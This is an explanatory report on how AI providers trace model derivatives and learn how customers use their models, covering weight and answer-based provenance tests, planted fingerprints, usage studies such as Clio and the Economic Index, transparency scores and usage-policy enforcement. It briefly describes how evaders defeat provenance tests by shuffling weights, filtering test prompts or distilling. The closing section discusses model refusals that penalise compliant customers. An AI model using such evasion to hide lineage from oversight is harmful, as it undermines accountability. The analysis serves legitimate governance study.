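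An integrator can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and train them on its own computers. Meta or Alibaba then receives neither the training examples nor the new model. If the integrator rents another company's training service, that company holds both.

### What uploaders declare on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. An uploader can name a model's parent in a field called "base_model", but the field is optional and unverified, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out in *modelDNA* (2026).

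*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such declarations to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. The trees include only the relationships that uploaders declared.

Most uploaders don't record which model theirs came from. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable parent information for 25.8%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base_model tag on 29.6% of 1.92 million models. Popular models are more likely to have parent information, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still lack it. Some models without a tag are originals with no parent to declare, but these are probably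 a small minority, since Lan and colleagues class 99.6% of all models on the site as fine-tuned.

These counts don't measure whether the tags are correct, so the error rate is unclear. Lan and colleagues say users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to filter out models listed as their own parent. When the tag is missing, the free-text description can help. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that took the first model name in each description found the right parent in 54.2% of 2,055 test cases. All of those models had a known parent, so the method would probably do worse on the whole site.

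Licence terms also get lost between generations. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of 320,065 derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and that the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans. A hospital that reads only the derivative's page could break Google's rules without having seen them.

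### Comparing weights

A tester who can get the weights of both models can check whether one came from the other without relying on what the uploader says. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a number. Their order is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 50 of a derivative still resembles unit 50 of its parent. There is no reason to expect this match between two models that started from separate random weights.

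Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure again. Do this 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as close to the other model as the unshuffled original was.

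The p-value, the probability of so close a match if the models were independent, is then

p = (1 + count) / (99 + 1)

Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with CodeLlama, which Meta made from it. Llama 2 was closer to CodeLlama than any of its 99 shuffled copies were, so p = (1 + 0) / 100 = 0.01. For Amber, an independently trained model of the same shape, they report p = 0.75, so about 74 shuffled copies were at least as close to Amber as Llama 2 was.

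The lowest p-value that 99 shuffles can produce is 0.01, which isn't strong evidence when a tester checks many pairs. Among the 141 unrelated pairs in the study, one or two should have a p-value that low by chance. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a statistic that can give much lower p-values. They match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, and calculate how closely the matching follows the original order. The distribution this correlation would have by chance is known, so they can calculate a p-value without shuffling. They then combine the results from all 32 layers. For Llama 2 and CodeLlama, the combined p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's number format.

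The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models. One of those models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a derivative can defeat this test by shuffling its units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test. It pairs one model's units with the other's twice, using two sets of weights that an evader would have to shuffle together, and checks whether the pairings agree. The second test also works on models of different shapes, and they used it to identify which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it pruned that model (cut parts out of it) to make Llama 3.2 3B. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for unrelated pairs of models were spread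 evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Neither test can tell whether one model came from the other or both came from a third.

How well a comparison works after pruning depends on what the tester measures. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), directly comparing parameters showed almost no similarity after pruning. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input, and found similarity above 0.98 for every pruned model tested.

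Merged models have several parents. A merge is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights:

merged model ≈ α₁ × parent 1 + α₂ × parent 2 + …, with the α's adding up to 1

Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in every model and solve for the α's by least squares. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates came within 0.011 of the true proportions. Their tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. They tested it on 15 models with documented parents, comparing each with eight candidates. It identified all 13 parents that were among the candidates and made no false matches in the other 107 pairs. This is encouraging, but with so few pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%.

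### Comparing answers

When a suspect model runs behind an API, the tester can see only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text with the same token as its parent. They send the suspect and its possible parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and count how often the first token matches.

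Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the count needs a baseline. Nikolić and colleagues measure this baseline with control models, which are comparable to the candidate parent but developed independently. The suspect must agree with the candidate more often than with any control, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspect agrees with the candidate on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 33%. The z-test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

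z = (0.40 − 0.33) / √(2 × 0.365 × 0.635 / 1,000) ≈ 3.3

Here 0.365 is the average of the two rates and 0.635 is 1 minus that average. The p-value is about 0.0006. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.15, which is little evidence. The tester repeats the calculation for each control and lowers the threshold to account for the repeated tests. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, the next below 0.05 / 9, and so on.

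Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the parents they named were right. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because a large sample picks up slight similarities between unrelated models, as might happen with two medical models trained on similar data. The choice of controls matters even more. With four random controls on the more varied of two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the matches were right, though nearly all were right if the tester already suspected a particular parent.

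The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy on much larger commercial models is uncertain. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, likewise assumes that the suspect model's operator doesn't detect and filter the test prompts.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that give exact p-values using only a suspect model's answers. Models tend to memorize text seen late in training better than text seen early, so if a suspect model's memorization follows the order of the provider's training data, it is unlikely to have been trained independently. The tests are expensive to run, and an outside auditor would need at least part of the training order, which many providers are reluctant to disclose.

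### Fingerprints planted before release

A provider can also prepare for a dispute before releasing a model by training it to answer a secret random string with a fixed reply. It can later send the string to any suspect model it can query. If the reply is long and random, an unrelated model has almost no chance of giving it by accident, so false positives should be very rare.

In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the fingerprints still worked after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save space. Most also survived fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. But a provider can't add a fingerprint to weights that people have already downloaded. And once it reveals the string that triggers the fingerprint's reply to prove where a model came from, other companies can block that string or train their models to stop giving the reply.

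Distillation is a problem for all three approaches. A company that distils a model trains a new model on the old one's answers, without copying any weights. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent of the old one, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect distillation.

| Change to the model | Comparing weights | Comparing answers | Planted fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
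| Further training | Usually detectable | Usually detectable, unless the training was very heavy | Usually survives |
| Merging | Detectable, often with the proportions | Probably harder as the parent's share shrinks | May fade as the parent's share shrinks |
| Pruning | Depends on the measure | Probably harder after heavy pruning | May weaken |
| Distillation | Not detectable | Perhaps detectable, but hard to tell from fine-tuning | Probably lost, since the copied answers don't include the secret reply |

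### Composer and Kimi, Pangu and Qwen

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model.

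Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a public post and said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation, according to the software developer Willison (2026), who quotes the post on his blog. It added that Cursor used Kimi through the training and hosting platform of another company, Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot may therefore have known about Composer from its contracts, but Fireworks was better placed to see the training itself.

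An outsider would have struggled to establish Composer's connection to Kimi by testing, because Cursor sells Composer as a service and there were no public weights to compare. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the base model's, a far heavier modification than Llemma's. Under EU law, a company that modifies a model heavily enough can count as a provider. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Cursor is now training new models from scratch, which would end the connection to Kimi.

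The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE started with a test. Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025, and on 4 July an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pangu Pro has 72 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has 14 billion, so a tester can't compare their weights number by number. HonestAGI instead measured how widely the attention weights vary within each layer and compared the resulting curves. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

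Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, The Decoder reports. It also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse code without copying weights. The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it is only a similarity score, so it doesn't show how often an independently trained model would score as high. Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis during the dispute, and whether Huawei copied Alibaba's weights remains unresolved.

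### One suspect or every descendant

A provider can often establish whether a suspect model is related to its own, especially if it can get the weights. To find every descendant, it would first need a list of suspects, and Hugging Face supplies part of one. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to check a typical 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one computer would need about 11 years to scan the site's 2.9 million repositories, and a hundred computers would need about 40 days. If the tool wrongly matched even 1% of the repositories, the provider would have up to 29,000 false matches to sort out. A correct match would show that a derivative exists, but not whether any hospital runs it.

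Such a scan would also miss private derivatives. If the triage integrator fine-tunes Llama on its own computers and ships the result inside its software, there is no repository to scan and no public API to query. Meta would have to find out that the software exists and then persuade the integrator to allow a test, and by then it could ask the integrator which model it had used.

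## What do published usage studies and transparency scores reveal about use?

A provider that runs its own model and keeps the text of conversations can study use in bulk without contacting customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such studies. They show what kinds of work people use models for, and the newer ones include businesses. But the studies mostly sort conversations by content, which is a poor guide to how much an organisation depends on the answers.

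### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn what people do with Claude without having staff read their chats. Claude does most of the reading instead:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
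3. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. For a large dataset, k can run to many thousands.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
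6. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Claude also arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to requests for a dark comedy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of ways to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off in step 4. In step 6, Claude grades each description from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains only general details).

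Suppose Clio processed the nurse's notes from the triage software. Claude would reduce each note to something like "summarise a patient's symptoms in three lines", and the notes would probably end up in a group called "Summarise clinical notes". Clio would leave out the hospital's name, because Tamkin and colleagues count anything that identifies a small organisation as private. Step 4 might then remove the whole group. The integrator sends every hospital's notes under one account, so even thousands of notes a day could fall below the minimum number of accounts.

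Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew in advance. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private data in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so providers can afford to study millions. The accuracy figure may be somewhat high, because a model wrote the test chats to fit set categories, and real conversations drift between topics. The accuracy test also didn't measure whether Clio could identify why someone was asking.

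The published results covered one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the company's chat product. They excluded every business customer.

Anthropic sees more when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. It turns off the minimum group size and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. It also includes some of its direct API traffic, but excludes traffic from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Using Clio this way, Anthropic found several accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission, and a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam through requests that did not individually break the rules.

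Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and then ran Clio on those alone. Anthropic could probably do the same for emergency medicine, and it might find the triage integrator that way because it can trace safety runs back to accounts. However, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio only finds patterns across many conversations and can miss rare but consequential uses. Clio would also miss the integrator if it had a zero-retention agreement or bought Claude through Bedrock.

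### What a formal privacy guarantee adds

The evidence that Clio protects privacy comes from tests. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to offer a mathematical guarantee because Clio writes free-form descriptions, which could identify someone in many different ways. *Urania* (2025) presents a summarisation method with such a guarantee, called differential privacy.

Take a set of conversations D, and a second set D′ that is the same except that one conversation is missing. A method M is differentially private if, for any group of possible reports S,

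Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how strict the guarantee is, and smaller values are stricter. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a report that had a 1% chance of appearing without the nurse's note has at most a 2.7% chance with it. Someone who reads the report therefore learns very little about whether that note was in the data, no matter what else they already know.

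These methods add random noise to their calculations. *Urania* also uses keywords in place of Clio's free-form reading of conversations, and it outputs only keywords that several conversations share.

A privacy guarantee for one conversation gives much less protection to an organisation that has thousands. If the hospital sends 2,000 notes, the factor e^ε becomes e^(2,000ε), which is effectively no limit when ε = 1. To hide the hospital, the method has to treat all its notes as a single unit, which requires more noise or larger groups. A use that only ten hospitals share might then drop out of the report. A provider that publishes under a strict guarantee is therefore likely to publish less about the small, critical uses that outsiders most want to know about. The guarantee doesn't restrict what the provider can look up in its own logs.

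### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic publishes its broadest figures in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that rely on the same kind of private analysis. The September 2025 edition was the first to examine enterprise use of its API. Citing that edition, Semafor reported in *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) that three-quarters of companies working with Claude use it for "full task delegation", handing over whole pieces of work. The figure more likely describes a share of API use, because the Index classifies conversations, not companies. One integrator with a million requests would then count for more than a thousand small firms with 500 each.

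In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) used data from November 2025 and had Claude answer further questions about each transcript, including what skills were involved, how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the use was for work, education or personal life. Claude judged success from the transcript, so it might count a well-written summary as a success even if the summary left out a patient's chest pain.

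The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai use in that edition, up from 23% three months earlier. Anthropic found that use by enterprise API customers had also become more concentrated. Growth in a few large applications could explain the API change, even if thousands of smaller customers used the models just as they had before.

Anthropic (2026) based the March edition on a single week, 5 to 12 February. For the June edition, it switched to sampling conversations every day and added a classifier that sorts what Claude produced into more than 30 types. The June edition seems to be the newest, since in mid-November Anthropic still listed 26 June as the date of the last update to the Index's website.

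The June edition covers ordinary chats, the Cowork agent, the coding agent Claude Code, and the "1P API", meaning API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. Anthropic says its direct API data comes mostly from businesses. The Index leaves out companies that buy Claude through Bedrock.

Anthropic classed about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The personal share of direct API traffic also rose at weekends but was lower overall. Of the chat and Cowork conversations classed as work, 20% produced documents or reports, 9% explanations, 7% draft emails, and 6% analyses or summaries.

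Daily sampling also shows when people use Claude. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. This is good evidence that people used Claude under time pressure, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have filed late without Claude.

### OpenAI's two studies

OpenAI has published separate studies of consumers and businesses. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a sample of conversations from consumer accounts, so no researcher had to read them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use in about a year. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The classification didn't cover business plans or the API, so it provides almost no information about products like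 the triage software.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) comes closer, combining usage data from enterprise customers with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Weekly messages in ChatGPT Enterprise grew about eightfold in a year, and the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens, which a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, grew about 320-fold. Some of the increase in reasoning tokens probably comes from newer models that reason more on every request. Workers said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, but time saved measures convenience more than dependence, because a worker who saves an hour a day can still do the job without the model.

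| Study | Sample and period | Channels covered | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | One million conversations, 2024 | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Every business customer |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Daily samples, spring 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and direct API | Bedrock customers; probably ZDR customers |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Sample of conversations up to mid-2025 | ChatGPT consumer plans | Business plans and the API |
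| *The state of enterprise AI* | Usage data and 9,000 workers, 2025 | OpenAI's enterprise customers | Probably companies that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft |

The logs behind all four studies record nothing after the model's answer. OpenRouter's study of its own traffic covers many companies' models but has the same limit.

### Why "summarise clinical notes" says little about care

Suppose a usage report says that customers asked a model to summarise clinical notes 100,000 times a day. With invented numbers, the requests might come from these sources:

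| Source | Requests a day | If the model stopped for an afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| A records company tidying its archive | 60,000 | The job would finish a day later |
| Clinics drafting letters that doctors rewrite | 38,000 | Doctors would write the letters themselves |
| The triage software | 2,000 | Patients could wait in the wrong order |

The category's total measures the volume of text, which has little to do with what would happen if customers could no longer use the model. An analyst would hardly notice the 2% drop if the triage integrator moved to another provider. The category would grow by 60% if the records company took on a second archive of the same size, even though no more care would depend on the model.

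A finer classification might separate emergency notes from letters, but not notes for the archive from notes for the queue. How much staff depend on the model also changes during the day. At 4 a.m., with three people waiting, a nurse can reread every note. On a crowded Saturday evening perhaps nobody can, though the requests look the same at both times.

The triage software would also rank low on other measures in the June edition. Anthropic found that conversations about better-paid work generally use more tokens, but noted some large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks, such as short questions and answers about whether two drugs interact, use only about a twentieth as many tokens.

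The Index's autonomy score, which runs from 1 to 5, measures how much Claude decides for itself within a conversation. Calculations, translations, and questions with direct answers scored lowest, while work with many possible results, such as building apps or games, scored highest. The triage summaries would probably score low because they leave Claude little to decide, even though the integrator's code acts on them without human approval.

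### Asking customers

Anthropic says that its analysis tool shows only what happens within conversations, and that it has to ask users what they do with Claude's outputs afterwards. It built Anthropic Interviewer, in which Claude conducts the interviews, to ask large numbers of users.

In April 2026 the company also launched a survey for the Economic Index and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than the logs for their occupations suggested. The sample leans heavily towards technical staff and managers, and people who use Claude a lot may overestimate what it can do. But the logs can't show work that people do with another company's model, or tasks that AI could do but that nobody has given it yet.

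Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, is based on 66 interviews about how AI was changing work at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. These findings bear more directly on dependence than any category of text does. A company that has hired fewer people because the model does part of the work can't simply return to its old way of working when the model is down. The study is too small to show how common this is, and it presumably provides little evidence about companies that tried Claude and gave it up.

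Anthropic also offers companies surveys that ask employees directly about their dependence on Claude. It released them on 28 October for companies on its Claude Enterprise plan, together with AI-written reports on their staff's use, as its *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced. According to Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?*, the default questions ask employees what would slow down or stop if they lost access to Claude. The answers go to the employer, and Anthropic says it accesses them only as far as it needs to run the service. If a hospital's staff answered that discharge letters would stop, the administrators would know, but Anthropic ordinarily would not.

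The reports sample conversations from up to 28 days, sort them by type of work and estimate what they cost, but they have a related gap. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* notes that they aren't available to companies that manage their own encryption keys, use a set-up designed for US health-privacy law, or run the model on their own cloud. Those companies are more likely than most to use Claude for sensitive work. The reports also cover only Anthropic's own chat, coding and office products, so a hospital couldn't use them to examine triage software that uses Claude through the API.

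### What the transparency index asks

Usage studies contain what a provider chose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an outside assessment that scored 13 companies' disclosures against a fixed list of 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 what happens downstream, including distribution, use and policies.

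The average score in 2025 was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may be due to the method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some of the drop is real, because a few companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2.

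Several downstream indicators ask about the matters that usage studies leave out:

| Indicator | What the company must disclose | What an answer would still leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise users | The top five enterprises using the model, across channels where the company has usage data | Smaller customers, and cloud customers it can't see |
| Government use | Its five largest government contracts for the model | What each agency does with it |
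| Consumer and enterprise usage | The share of each | Which enterprise uses are critical |
| Classification of usage data | Representative, anonymised data that sorts requests into categories | Purpose and consequence |
| Enforcement frequency | How often it enforces its usage policy | Violations it never noticed |

The first of these indicators requires a company to name top enterprise users only for channels where it has usage data, so a bank that buys Claude on Bedrock may not count even if it is one of the largest users. A company that earned all five points would still be unlikely to mention the triage integrator, because 2,000 short notes a day wouldn't put it among the top five.

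### How the companies scored

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three leaders (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The three leaders all focus on selling to businesses, which may well ask for this kind of information before they sign a contract.

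Usage data and the economic impact of models were among the areas where companies disclosed least, along with training data and computing power. A company can still have a decent downstream score because the 36 indicators cover rules as well as facts about use, and it can earn points for clear rules without disclosing anything about how customers use its models. For example, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more downstream information, such as their usage policies.

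Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws and a policy on how long the company keeps user data. It also disclosed things that OpenAI did not. So if OpenAI earned a point for naming its top enterprise users, listing its government contracts or reporting how often it enforces its policy, Anthropic earned that point too.

### What a score says about internal knowledge

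The Index measures what companies disclose, and a company may know far more than it publishes. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming who holds it. Meta, for example, could say that it has no figures for how much people use its open-weight models on other companies' servers, and name the hosts that have them. This rule is sensible, because otherwise the Index would penalise a company for how it distributes its model. The rule also directs outsiders to whoever can answer the question. But it also means that a point doesn't show whether the company itself has the information.

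A missing point is also ambiguous, because the company may lack the information or be withholding it. The indicator's subject can help show which. A company has signed its own government contracts, so if it doesn't list the five largest, it has probably decided not to or is bound by secrecy. It also knows its biggest direct customers from its invoices. Tamkin and colleagues mention one reason to withhold usage data, which is that it can reveal information about a provider's customers to competitors. If a company says nothing about the consequences of use, it is harder to tell whether it is withholding knowledge or has none.

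The scores are also more than a year old. Wan and colleagues finalised them before October 2025, so they do not reflect the three editions of the Economic Index that Anthropic published in 2026 or its interviews at 58 companies. That work might raise Anthropic's scores on indicators about categories of use and benefits, but it would not help with the names of its largest customers, which the Index's private analysis is designed to remove.

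## How are bans and conditions on high-stakes uses enforced?

Providers set rules for high-stakes work in their usage policies, which bind customers by contract. They ban some uses, such as designing weapons, and allow others with conditions, such as requiring a qualified person to check the model's answer before anyone acts on it. A provider can often spot a request for help with a weapon by reading it, but it can rarely tell from a request whether someone will check the answer.

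### Bans and conditions at three providers

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Area | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | Google, from 17 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Human review of high-stakes actions; ban on breaching others' systems | Ban on sabotage and break-ins; safety controls where the model runs dangerous equipment | Ban on disrupting infrastructure |
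| Medicine | Human review; a licensed professional involved in tailored advice | Qualified review and disclosure | Human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights |
| Law | As for medicine; law-enforcement uses need approval | Qualified review and disclosure; ban on criminal-justice decisions | As for medicine |
| Credit and employment | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure | As for medicine |
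| Weapons | Ban on development, procurement and use | Ban on design, production and targeting software | No separate rule; bans on violence and illegal activity |

"Disclosure" means the company using Claude must tell the person affected that it used AI, though it needn't name Anthropic or the model. OpenAI and Google don't require equivalent disclosure for high-stakes decisions.

None of the three providers bans hospitals, banks or power companies from using its models. Anthropic, for instance, bans using Claude to attack a power grid, but a utility can let Claude control plant equipment if it meets certain conditions. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must go into a safe state if the connection to Claude fails. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must enforce limits on things like speed,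 pressure or dose.

Providers can allow exceptions even to their bans. OpenAI can approve a particular partner for an otherwise prohibited use, and Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for government customers, as it did in the contract behind its dispute with the US defence department.

Google also publishes open-weight models for developers of health software, under a separate *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*. That policy lists automated decisions in certain fields under content intended to misinform, as Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* did before December 2024. This makes it unclear whether an automated decision made without intent to mislead breaks the rule. Google would also be unlikely to notice a breach, because a developer who runs the downloaded weights sends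 Google no requests.

### Whether the conditions cover business customers

Anthropic has changed whether its high-risk requirements cover business use. In 2024, *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced the requirements for uses including API products that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In August 2025, *Usage Policy update* limited them to consumer-facing outputs and excluded business-to-business interactions. The current policy has no such limit and applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual.

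According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the new text clarifies existing rules. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) likewise reports that the high-risk duties have not changed and that Anthropic has only defined more precisely when they apply. But this is a real change for some business customers. The triage integrator, for example, sells to hospitals, and patients never see the summaries, so it could reasonably have thought itself exempt until 12 November.

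The list of high-risk areas now has 11 entries, including credit, insurance, housing and employment. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that journalism is no longer on it. OpenAI's and Google's high-stakes rules do not distinguish between consumer and business use.

### Whether the triage software is covered

One of Anthropic's 11 areas is access to health care, which includes "setting triage or waitlist priority". The triage software does this. But Anthropic exempts internal summaries that aren't the final recommendation and fixed rules where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. The integrator could claim both exemptions, since Claude only writes a summary and the integrator's own code then looks for certain words.

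This argument is fairly weak, because Claude chooses which complaint to put first and no person steps in before the code acts on that choice. Still, an integrator could believe the argument in good faith and never set up a review.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* banned automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review. Since 20 November, a broader ban has covered "high-stakes actions", including any step that materially affects a person's safety or access to essential services. This includes moving a patient down an emergency queue, whether the model or the integrator's code does it.

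Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. The waiver doesn't cover triage, and would suit it poorly because moving one patient up the queue delays others.

### What would show a breach

Providers can detect some breaches from the text of a request and others from who the customer is. Checking many of the conditions would require facts about where people use the answer.

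| Rule | Provider | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No help with biological weapons | Anthropic | Usually the text |
| No suggestions about whom the police should arrest | Anthropic | Often the text |
| No hacking without the system owner's permission | Anthropic | The text shows the hacking, but the permission is in someone else's files |
| No national-security use without approval | OpenAI | The customer's identity, unless it buys through another company |
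| No direct resale of model access without approval | OpenAI | The customer's identity and line of business |
| Patients must know that AI was used | Anthropic | What the hospital tells them |
| Equipment must stop safely if the connection fails | Anthropic | A test of the equipment |
| A qualified person must review the recommendation | Anthropic | The hospital's staffing, permissions and working habits |

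Suppose the integrator adds a screen where a nurse approves each change to the queue. To meet Anthropic's condition, the nurse must have the training or experience to judge the recommendation, and a licence if the law requires one. The nurse must also have the authority to change the recommendation and must "meaningfully review" it before the patient moves in the queue. The screen doesn't alter the request to Claude, so Anthropic couldn't tell from the traffic whether the hospital complied.

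The hospital's own records would help somewhat. Thirty approvals in one minute would be strong evidence that the nurse hadn't read the notes. If the nurse changed only 1% of the moves, the software might be very good or the nurse might be trusting it too much. To find out which, the hospital could test the nurse on invented patients, with a few deliberately wrong summaries, and count how many the nurse caught, but Anthropic couldn't run that test through the API.

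### Refusals, blocks and warnings

Providers train models to refuse certain requests, but a model can judge only the text it receives. If the integrator asked for an urgency rating, Claude might refuse or add that a clinician should check the answer. The integrator could then write in the system prompt that a doctor reviews every rating. Claude could not confirm this, and refusing anyway would penalise customers who do have a doctor review every rating.

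A safety classifier can detect text that resembles prohibited content, but a match can be a poor guide to whether the customer has broken a rule. Anthropic's policy notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A classifier cannot check compliance with a clause about human review, because the text does not show whether a review took place.

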